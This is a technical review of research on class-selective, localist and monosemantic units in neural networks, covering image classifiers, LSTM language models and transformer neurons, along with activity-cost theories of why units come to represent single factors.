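The difference may be due to which layers dropout affects. Conv5 filters are always available during training if dropout affects only later layers, but dropout in conv5 removes any single filter half of the time, which may encourage the network to spread information across many filters. The small networks of Gale and colleagues had only slightly more localist units with 50% dropout than without it, and the number increased greatly only at higher rates. None of these studies tested such rates in conv5, so the results do not show whether convolutional networks would respond the same way.

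Batch normalisation had a clearer effect. During training, it shifts and rescales each unit's activations so that their mean and spread are similar from one batch of images to the next. Adding it to all the convolutional layers raised accuracy slightly, to 50.5%, but considerably reduced the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues speculated that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. But it shifts and rescales each unit separately, so any rotation would have to come from changes in the weights.

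Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found a similar effect with CCMAS. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalisation and four without. Batch normalisation substantially lowered CCMAS but increased the mutual information between a unit's activation and the image's class. Both can happen if a unit distinguishes several classes instead of responding mainly to one. Batch normalisation may also lower CCMAS by preventing units from being inactive for nearly all images, since such units can have a misleadingly high CCMAS. But that would not explain the fall in the number of concept detectors, which is measured differently.

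Wider layers had more unique detectors, up to a point. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers and tripled the number of conv5 units from 256 to 768. The new network had single-unit detectors for many more concepts, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening conv5 further to 1,024 or 2,048 units made little difference. Some of the initial increase may be due to removing the fully connected layers, because conv5 then fed the output layer directly.

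### Ablation and shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the most selective units were the most important. They silenced units one at a time in three types of network and measured how much the error on test images increased. In small networks trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity (CCMAS) and its importance was only .095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −.428, so the more selective units tended to be less important. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, silencing selective units was no more harmful than silencing others.

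These tests used the error over all classes, which can hide severe damage to one class. Zhou and colleagues silenced a unit for beds in an AlexNet that recognised 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

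More than half of the conv5 units in this network caused a loss of over ten points in some class when silenced. Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will suffer most by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the rotated layer, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than silencing individual units. Units with a higher CCMAS tended to cause larger losses in one class. Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to a unit's importance for the whole task, but a better guide for a particular class.

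A unit that matters to a class is not necessarily localist. Removing the bed unit affected at least two classes, but the network could still recognise both. Silencing the ten most important conv5 units for a class one after another reduced its accuracy by a little over 40 points on average, while silencing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. This suggests that groups of fairly specialised units represent each scene.

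Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, which a network has to memorise. They silenced more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster and were more sensitive to random noise in their units. The researchers' explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing any part of the network is more likely to cause mistakes.

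This comparison did not measure selectivity. When Martin shuffled digit labels, units became less selective for the labels, so a network that depends more on each unit does not necessarily have more selective units. A unit can be important because its activation helps encode many memorised images.

Dropout did not remove this dependence on individual units. With dropout rates of 10% to 30%, networks trained on shuffled digit labels stayed accurate until the share of silenced units reached the rate used in training, then soon began to fail. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can make just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in training. This resembles the idea that small networks form duplicate localist units as protection, but the copies here could equally be parts of a distributed code.

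### Adding selectivity to the loss

Comparing trained networks does not easily separate the effect of selectivity from the effects of their other differences. For example, Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors usually learned a new image task better. The detectors may have helped, or better training may have produced both the detectors and the higher accuracy. Silencing a unit shows only how a finished network performs without a unit it learned to use. A network that never had the unit might have learned another solution.

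Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and they added a term for selectivity to it:

loss = −Σ *y*₍c₎ log(*ŷ*₍c₎) − *αS*

In the first term, *y*₍c₎ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and *ŷ*₍c₎ is the probability the network gives to class *c*. The term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. *S* is the network's mean CCMAS, averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers so that layers with many units did not count more.

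Training can reduce the loss by making units less selective when *α* is negative and more selective when *α* is positive. If *S* is .35, for example, the second term adds .35 to the loss when *α* is −1 and subtracts .35 when *α* is +1. A larger absolute value of *α* gives selectivity more weight relative to correct answers. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 200 classes has a classification loss of about 5.3.

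CCMAS suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can calculate how to raise or lower it. B-sel would be much harder to use because it is zero for nearly every unit in an image classifier and usually stays at zero after a small change in the weights, which would leave backpropagation without a useful gradient.

The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity. The third column converts the mean CCMAS into the ratio for a single unit with that score.

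| Network | Mean CCMAS | Mean activation for best class ÷ mean for the rest | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no selectivity term | .35 | 2.1 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, *α* = −1 | .22 | 1.6 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, *α* = −3 | .12 | 1.3 | about the same as with no term |
| ResNet20, no selectivity term | .22 | 1.6 | baseline |
| ResNet20, reduced 2.5-fold | .09 | 1.2 | unchanged |
| ResNet20, reduced 20-fold | .01 | 1.0 | about 2 points lower |
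| VGG16, no selectivity term | .35 | 2.1 | baseline |
| VGG16, reduced 5-fold | .07 | 1.2 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, reduced 10-fold | .03 | 1.1 | about 1 point lower |

In ResNet18, accuracy was highest at *α* = −1 and began to suffer below about −3.5. The CIFAR-10 networks did not improve, but they lost very little accuracy even when their units responded only slightly more to one class than to others. Normal training therefore produces more selectivity than these networks need.

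Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three designs, even at the smallest positive *α* the researchers tried, .1. At *α* = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. In ResNet20, an *α* of .7 lowered accuracy by about five points. Many units in ResNet20 also stopped responding to any image, which could have reduced the network's capacity. The researchers prevented this with a version of the ReLU that never becomes completely inactive, but accuracy still fell.

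The effects depended partly on depth. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Reducing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at most and made ResNet20 worse. Increasing selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy in both networks, although one might expect class-selective units to be useful close to the output.

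These experiments keep the images, task and network design the same, so they provide stronger evidence about cause than comparisons between different networks. But the extra term may change more than selectivity. The improvement in ResNet18 might come from less overfitting in general, and a comparison with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help to rule this out.

The results also provide little evidence about localist units. A mean CCMAS of .35 indicates only a mild preference. Raising CCMAS need not produce localist units either, because a unit that responds to just a few members of one class can have the maximum score. A network could therefore satisfy the positive term without learning any unit that detects a whole class.

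### Whether the selectivity is removed or rotated

A network might reduce the CCMAS of its units by rotating its representation, so that class-selective directions still exist but no longer align with single units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

One test used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations. If the extra term had only rotated the code, networks trained with and without it should have been as similar as two networks trained with it from different initial weights. They were less similar at nearly every strength of the term in ResNet18 and at every strength in ResNet20, and the difference grew as the term got stronger. The term therefore did more than rotate the code, but the comparison does not show how much of the loss of selectivity came from this further change.

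The other test searched directly for hidden selectivity by finding the rotation of each layer that gave the highest mean CCMAS. This maximum fell as the pressure against selectivity increased, so the researchers concluded that training had reduced selectivity in all directions. But the maximum always stayed above the selectivity of the actual units, and it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Much of the selectivity near the output may therefore have moved to directions that combine several units.

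CCMAS can also fall without any rotation. Suppose a unit's average activation is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else, which gives a CCMAS of .5. Adding 7 to all its activations raises the averages to 10 and 8 and lowers CCMAS to .11. The unit still separates cats from other images just as well, and the next layer can subtract the 7. When searching for the best rotation, the researchers shifted each direction so that its lowest activation was zero, which removes any such constant. Part of the gap between the best rotation and the actual units could therefore come from this shift rather than the rotation.

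Constant shifts cannot explain the whole effect, because the term also reduced precision, and adding a constant does not change precision. The units did become less dedicated to individual classes.

ResNet18 became more accurate at *α* = −1, so its hidden layers must still have contained the class information that the output layer needed. A code can have low CCMAS in every direction and still identify a class from many small differences between units. Most likely, training replaced some of the selective code with a more distributed one, and the layers closest to the output kept more of their selectivity in combinations of units.

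### Class-selective units in the first epoch

It is not obvious why networks develop so much selectivity if they can do without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) measured CCMAS throughout the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers within the first 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

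The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 showed the early rise only in their last two groups. In all three networks, mean CCMAS settled at about .2 to .3 in the first two groups, .4 in the third and .7 in the fourth.

Silencing the most selective units in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, most clearly in the third group. Even in those epochs, silencing randomly chosen units did more damage. In the last group, the selective units were more important than the randomly chosen ones throughout training.

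The researchers then suppressed selectivity in the first three groups with the same kind of loss term that Leavitt and Morcos used. When the term was strong (*α* = −20), the timing made a large difference.

| When the term was active | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1 or later | Almost none |
| Only for the first four epochs | Lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

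Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units are essential in the first epoch, and that those left in a trained network are mostly remnants of this phase. They suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a linear one, so early layers can learn crude class preferences that later layers pass on to the output. As evidence, they report that the codes of early and late layers were unusually similar at the start of training.

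The third group of networks in the table missed the normal early rise in selectivity but still recovered to the usual accuracy, so the early rise helps learning but does not seem "essential" for a good final result. The strength of the regularisation term may matter too. At *α* = −20, a mean CCMAS of .2 adds 4 to the loss, compared with a loss of about 6.9 for a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. A term this large could disrupt learning before the network has found any useful features. At *α* = −1, applying the term from the start of training made little difference.

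Extra selectivity did not help early in training either, and encouraging it during the first epoch or the first four epochs reduced accuracy. Selectivity may therefore be a by-product of how these networks begin to learn, and forcing it above its normal level does not speed up learning.

### Recent attempts to get one meaning per unit

Researchers now often call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing. The term is broader than "localist", because the thing can be a texture or a part of an object, and researchers rarely require a complete gap between the unit's activations for that thing and its activations for everything else.

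*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports tests of topographic training, which arranges units on an imaginary surface and encourages neighbours to respond in similar ways. In vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this method concentrated the parts of the network responsible for its answers but did not make individual units more monosemantic. The measure of monosemanticity used only the 100 classes as possible meanings, so it could have missed units that became more selective for textures or object parts. The paper also acknowledges that differences in accuracy complicate one of its comparisons. It therefore offers no example of training that made units more selective but reduced accuracy. The losses that Leavitt and Morcos measured remain the clearest evidence that making units more selective can reduce accuracy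 in image networks.

Other methods avoid this drawback by leaving the trained network's function unchanged. *DUNE* (2026) splits a unit with several meanings into subunits, each connected to a different group of units in the layer below. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original unit's, so the network's output stays the same. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to express a layer's activations through a larger set of rarely active units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies them to models of images and text. Both methods can make a network easier to interpret, but they do not show what training conditions would lead it to develop such units by itself.

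## Single-feature units in language models

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next character or word, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. The training text has no labels for features such as "plural" or "inside a quotation". But the next word can depend on something that appeared many steps earlier, and a recurrent network has to carry that information in its hidden layer while it processes the words in between. If this kind of memory leads to dedicated units, language models should have them too.

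### How an LSTM unit remembers

Researchers have looked for such units mostly in LSTMs. For a single LSTM unit, the equations are

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*C̃*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*C*ₜ)

*C* is the content of the unit's memory cell, *C̃* is a new value between −1 and 1 that the unit could store, and *h* is the activation that other units receive. The tanh function keeps that activation between −1 and 1. The forget gate *f*, input gate *i* and output gate *o* lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at every word.

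Suppose a unit has to store the fact that the subject of *the boy near the cars greets the guy* is singular. At *boy*, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the cell drops its old content and stores a new value, say −1. During *near the cars*, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at −1. The output gate opens just before the verb, and the activation is tanh(−1), or −.76. If the forget gate were .9 instead, the stored value would decay to −.73 after three words and −.12 after 20.

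Each unit has its own gates, so a network can keep one feature for a long time by storing it in a unit whose gates block new input, while the other units change with every word. Spreading the feature over many units would require coordinating all their gates. This reason for dedicated units is separate from the need to avoid ambiguous blends. It may also help explain why Martin's LSTMs had no localist units for words, since the network had to keep every word in a list until the same moment and gained nothing from timing them separately.

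### Quotation marks, line lengths and sentiment

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time. They found individual cells that kept track of quotations, brackets and the length of a line. A cell that tracks quotations is useful because the network will eventually have to predict the closing mark, which may come long after the opening one.

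The researchers found these cells by looking at how activations changed along a passage, and did not measure selectivity. Many other cells had no recognisable role. The quotation cell might pass a localist test if none of its activations inside quotations overlapped with those outside. A cell for line length could not, because its activation changes gradually with position and does not fall into two groups.

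The best-known example is a unit for sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on Amazon product reviews. They used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Classification from one unit was correct for about 92% of reviews, and using all 4,096 raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Holding the unit at a high or low value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

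If half the reviews are positive, an accuracy of 92% corresponds to a maximum informedness of about .84, close to the .82 of AlexNet's butterfly unit. The unit's activations for positive and negative reviews still overlap. In a test set of 25,000 reviews, about 2,000 fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the unit's B-sel is zero.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy barely changed, and a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units did better than one using the sentiment unit alone. Many units therefore carried information about sentiment, though one represented it unusually well. Because this test concerns only the classifier, it does not show whether the language model itself relied on the unit when predicting text.

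### Two units for grammatical number

Lesions in a working language model give stronger evidence. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, investigated how a network makes a verb agree with its subject. They gave the network each sentence up to the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verb forms, such as *greets* and *greet*. The network was correct if it gave the right form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

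Gulordava and colleagues trained the network on Wikipedia in 2018, without extra training on agreement. It had two hidden layers of 650 LSTM units and an output unit for each of 50,000 words. Lakretz and colleagues silenced the 1,300 hidden units one at a time and tested the network on 600 sentences of each type. Silencing either unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had an unusually large effect on accuracy. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

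| Example | Words between subject and verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 0 | 100% | – | – |
| The boy most probably greets | 2 | 99.9% | – | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 2 | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 3 | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 3 | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 3 | 99.2% | – | – |
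| The boy near the cars greets | 3 | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 3 | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 3 | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 4 | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Each unit opens its input gate mainly for its own kind of subject. After the other kind, its cell holds little, and silencing the unit has little effect. Both units have output weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verb forms, so a single unit can help with every verb. Letter units in the word-list networks had a similar advantage over word units, because each letter unit could help with 30 words.

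The lesions had little effect when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs. They reduced accuracy most, often to about chance, when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, even if that noun was a name like *Pat* only two words after the subject. Accuracy also fell somewhat when three words without a noun came in between. Lesioning the plural unit lowered accuracy by about 21 points on sentences like *the boys near the cars greet*, even though copying the number of the nearest noun would have given the right answer.

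The network also encoded number over short distances in other units. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all these other units just after the subject appeared. The classifier still worked for the next few words, but it gave the wrong number at *cars* in *the boy near the cars* because the units now represented the number of the latest noun. Ten of these units also had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs. Silencing those ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than silencing random groups of ten did.

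The network therefore had a distributed code for grammatical number over short distances and a pair of dedicated units for long ones. Both codes emerged in one network, from one body of text and one training objective, which rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons between networks. Unlike the distributed code, the dedicated units protect the subject's number from interference by later nouns. Lakretz and colleagues also obtained the main findings with different initial weights and other settings, so the units are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

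### The unit that controls the gates

To find what controls when the number units keep their content, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that represent sentence structure. They labelled each word with its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, which rises when phrases open and falls when they close. They then trained a linear model to predict this depth from the hidden layers, and it explained 85% of the variation. A small group of units had especially large weights in the linear model, and silencing the group reduced accuracy on most of the tasks with an interfering noun.

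The activity of one member of this group, unit 1150, rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when another verb came between them. The unit also had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. The other syntax units had no pattern that was easy to interpret.

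The researchers did not report the effect of silencing unit 1150 alone, so the evidence for its role comes only from its activity and connections. They also did not calculate B-sel or compare the number units' activations across ordinary text. The carefully constructed sentences show that the two units distinguish singular from plural subjects, but not that they respond only to number. English number has only two values, so a number unit can fail in far fewer ways than a unit that must separate one word from 299 others.

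### How much the networks had to hold

Dedicated units can also develop for features that require little memory. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *'Indicatements' that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a unit that identified the ends of words and, by extension, some boundaries between meaningful parts within words, such as a stem and its suffix. Recognising these boundaries requires only the last few characters. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, correlated the activity of LSTM units with many linguistic features and found that different units responded to different kinds of feature. Some of these features belong to the current word, so the network does not need to remember them. A correlation is a much weaker standard than a gap, but these results make it hard to argue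 that specialised units require long-term memory.

The several-items account makes the narrower prediction that units become more selective as a network has to keep more things apart. None of these studies varied that number during training. In the agreement task, the network must not confuse the subject with a later noun. The sentences differ in the distance between subject and verb and in the number of nouns, but the researchers tested one trained network on all of them. They did not train separate networks on text with more or less to remember, as Bowers and colleagues did with lists.

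In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences with one dependency inside another, such as *the boys that the father near the cars watches greet the guy*. At *cars*, the network has to keep track of both the singular *father* and the plural *boys*. The long-range units were already storing the number of the outer subject, so the inner verb depended on the short-range units, which followed the nearest noun. The network did worse than chance on such inner verbs, while people stayed above chance.

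This network did not develop a second pair of dedicated units, even though nested sentences require it to hold two grammatical numbers at once. Such sentences may be too rare on Wikipedia to influence training much. Training networks on two sets of artificial text could test this, with nested sentences common in one set and absent from the other, and the same vocabulary and number of verbs in both. If rarity is the reason, the networks trained on nested sentences should develop more number units, or more selective ones.

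### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, remove much of the need to carry information forward. They keep a separate vector for each earlier word, and a mechanism called attention draws on all of these vectors at every step. The network can choose *greets* by using the vector for *boy*, instead of storing "singular" in one hidden state during *near the cars*. If dedicated units arose only because a single state had to carry such information, transformers should have fewer of them.

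The hidden units of transformers, usually called neurons, are in feed-forward layers between the attention steps. Each unit adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running vector for the current word. A unit can depend on distant text because attention brings in information from other words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer unit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Like Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell, this unit represents a property of the surrounding passage, but it does not have to carry that property from one word to the next.

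From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation range, so one neuron can have two jobs and still contribute two single-job poles. Another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates challenge the view, held by most researchers for several years, that few neurons in language models have a single meaning. Anthropic (2023) had described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and a common explanation was feature superposition.

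### What counts as one job

Cammarata judges whether one idea, perhaps with small related offshoots, explains what activates the neuron. There is no fixed threshold, and Cammarata points out that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single thing and how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

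Two later studies use different criteria. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. It groups the resulting circuits into "modes", the kinds of computation the neuron takes part in. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, judges neurons by what they contribute to the model's output instead of by what activates them.

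| Criterion | What has to be single | What counts as evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localist unit | An item or category that researchers can list | Every activation | – |
| Cammarata | The main idea that explains one pole | Mainly strong activations | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | The kind of computation | Circuits behind strong activations | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode |
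| Shone and Dunlap | The concept the neuron contributes at one time | The neuron's output in sampled cases | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |

Cammarata can identify a neuron's idea after seeing its responses, which is the clearest difference from a localist test. One neuron first detected *iy*, then during training came to detect *diy* and later *do it yourself*, which does not contain *iy*. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and treats the result as one job. In a localist test with the three strings as separate items, the neuron would fail for each one if its activations for them overlapped. It could pass the test for a category that included all three, but choosing a category to fit the neuron's responses makes the test much easier. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a similar objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability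 research at Google DeepMind, that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

Shone and Dunlap's criterion can give the opposite result from a test based on inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds the name *John* in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The topics that activate the neuron suggest that it mixes computing and the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases. Their 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

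B-sel uses a neuron's whole range of activations, so a weak response to one member of a category can reduce the measure to zero. But when Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which is a good reason to ignore the rest when asking what a neuron does for the network.

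None of the three criteria requires a neuron to respond to every example of its concept. AlexNet's butterfly unit could meet Cammarata's standard even though some Monarchs do not activate it at all. Tigges and colleagues tested how well written descriptions predict a neuron's responses. Given only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text. Passages about other steamships would be a harder test for a *Titanic* neuron.

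The share of neurons judged interpretable depends heavily on the judging method. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has now used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and judged about 70% to have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and the network has not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

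### From one neuron to a whole circuit

A neuron with a single function can share that function with other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Individually interpretable units can therefore form a distributed code, just as units for letters form a distributed code for a word.

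Research on agreement also suggests that transformers use groups of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found subject–verb agreement circuits made of ordinary neurons that were about as small and accurate as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This is evidence that neurons can be studied without first translating them into other features. However, the study did not identify a singular unit and a plural unit whose loss would disable long-distance agreement, as Lakretz and colleagues did in the LSTM.

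### Why transformer neurons might specialise

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compressing features everywhere in a transformer would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the running vector for each word than in the neurons. Neurons could then specialise even though features overlap elsewhere in the network. The argument concerns how a well-trained network should use its capacity, which is a different pressure from having to hold several words at once.

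Network design may also matter. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with the same data and network size, but with changes intended to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for particular cars. These judgements were again looser than a localist test, but they suggest that some units with apparently unrelated meanings result from poor learning in deep layers.

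*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares training conditions more directly. The researchers trained a transformer with a TopK rule, which lets only the most active neurons pass on their activations, and compared it with an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated the neuron most, then used it to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was 87% for the sparse model, and the reported improvement of 43% implies about 61% for the ordinary one. Limiting how many neurons could be active therefore made their responses much easier to predict. One neuron in the sparse model responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. The test cannot show whether either neuron was localist, because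 it does not measure the gap between a neuron's activation for its concept and its activation for everything else.

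## Activity costs, task structure and one factor per unit

The TopK rule in *Sparse Transformer* caps the number of neurons that can be active. A milder way to limit activity is to add a penalty for it to the loss, so that training favours the correct solution with the least activity. Neuroscientists have studied this kind of penalty because neurons use energy when they fire. They have worked out when the code that uses the least energy has each unit represent a single underlying factor, such as an object's position or colour.

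### The cheapest code for two factors

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, considered hidden units whose activations are weighted sums of the factors:

*z* = *Me* + *b*

Here *e* contains the values of the factors, *z* the activations, *M* the weights and *b* a constant for each unit. No activation can be negative, and the output layer must recover the data exactly from the activations. Among codes that meet these requirements, the best has the lowest average sum of squared activations. The size of the output weights is fixed, because otherwise the network could shrink every activation and compensate with larger output weights. Later versions of the problem instead add the squared weights to the quantity being minimized.

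Suppose two factors vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The table compares a code that mixes them with one that keeps them separate. A unit's average squared activation is its variance plus the square of its mean, and here the mean equals the constant.

| | Mixed code | One factor per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | .8*e*₁ − .6*e*₂ + 1.4 | *e*₁ + 1 |
| Unit 2 | .6*e*₁ + .8*e*₂ + 1.4 | *e*₂ + 1 |
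| Cost of the variances | .67 | .67 |
| Cost of the constants | 3.92 | 2.00 |
| Total cost | 4.59 | 2.67 |

Both codes carry the same information, since one is a rotation of the other. The mixed code has a higher activity cost because its units can fall further below zero before the constant is added. Unit 1 reaches .8 × (−1) − .6 × 1 = −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4 to stay non-negative. If activations could be negative, neither code would need constants and their activity costs would be equal.

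Whittington and colleagues proved that when factors are independent and have equal range and variance, the code of this form with the lowest penalty never mixes two factors in one unit. It may use several units for the same factor, because four copies, each with half the activation and half the output weights, have the same total penalty as one unit.

They also trained networks on data made from six independent factors. Networks with one hidden layer learned separate groups of units for the factors, but only when activations were non-negative and training penalized both activity and weights. A sparsity constraint did not have this effect. In networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were weighted sums of them, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed the inputs.

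### Which combinations have to occur

Real factors are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that they do not have to be. What matters most is whether the factors can reach their extreme values together. For two factors, the cheapest code keeps them in separate units if, for every pair of non-zero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

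(min(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂))² + 2*w*₁*w*₂ cov(*s*₁, *s*₂) > (*w*₁ min *s*₁)² + (*w*₂ min *s*₂)²

The factors *s*₁ and *s*₂ have their means subtracted, and the sign of each is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The left side is the cost of one mixed unit and the right side is the cost of two separate units, leaving out the terms that both costs share.

For example, if two factors can each be low, medium or high (−1, 0 or 1), there are nine combinations. The table applies the inequality with weights of equal size and whichever signs most favour mixing.

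| Combinations in the data | Mixed unit | Separate units | Cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally often | 4.00 | 2.00 | separate |
| All except medium–medium | 4.00 | 2.00 | separate |
| All nine, with low–low and high–high ten times as often | 2.67 | 2.00 | separate |
| All except low–low | 1.28 | 1.53 | mixed |

In the third row, the factors have a correlation of .75, yet the code with the lowest activity cost still separates them. Removing low–low has a much larger effect because the two factors are then never at their lowest together. A unit that adds them therefore needs a smaller constant, which lowers the activity cost of mixing. If all four extreme combinations occur, however rarely, the lowest-cost code separates the factors. This depends on requiring perfect accuracy. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network ignores very rare combinations if it can give up some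 accuracy to reduce activity cost.

In one test of this idea, networks with ReLUs and costs on activity and weights received images with a single bright pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, separate units coded the two factors. Removing extreme combinations made units increasingly mixed, so that they coded both factors, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the extreme combinations in place caused less mixing.

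### One factor is not one item

A unit that codes one factor is usually not a localist unit for an item. In the example with nine combinations, the unit for the first factor has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, and each value occurs for three combinations. Its B-sel for any single combination is therefore 0. It could pass a test for the category "first factor high", because its activation is 2 for those three combinations and at most 1 for the other six. If the factor varied continuously, like the angle of a line, there would be no gap between the high activations and the rest.

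A unit that encodes one factor is also a localist unit when that factor is the presence of one item. Whittington and colleagues extend their theory to categories and predict a separate group of units for each category the network has to report. They suggest that this could explain "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to one person or concept, but note that a sparsity constraint could also explain them.

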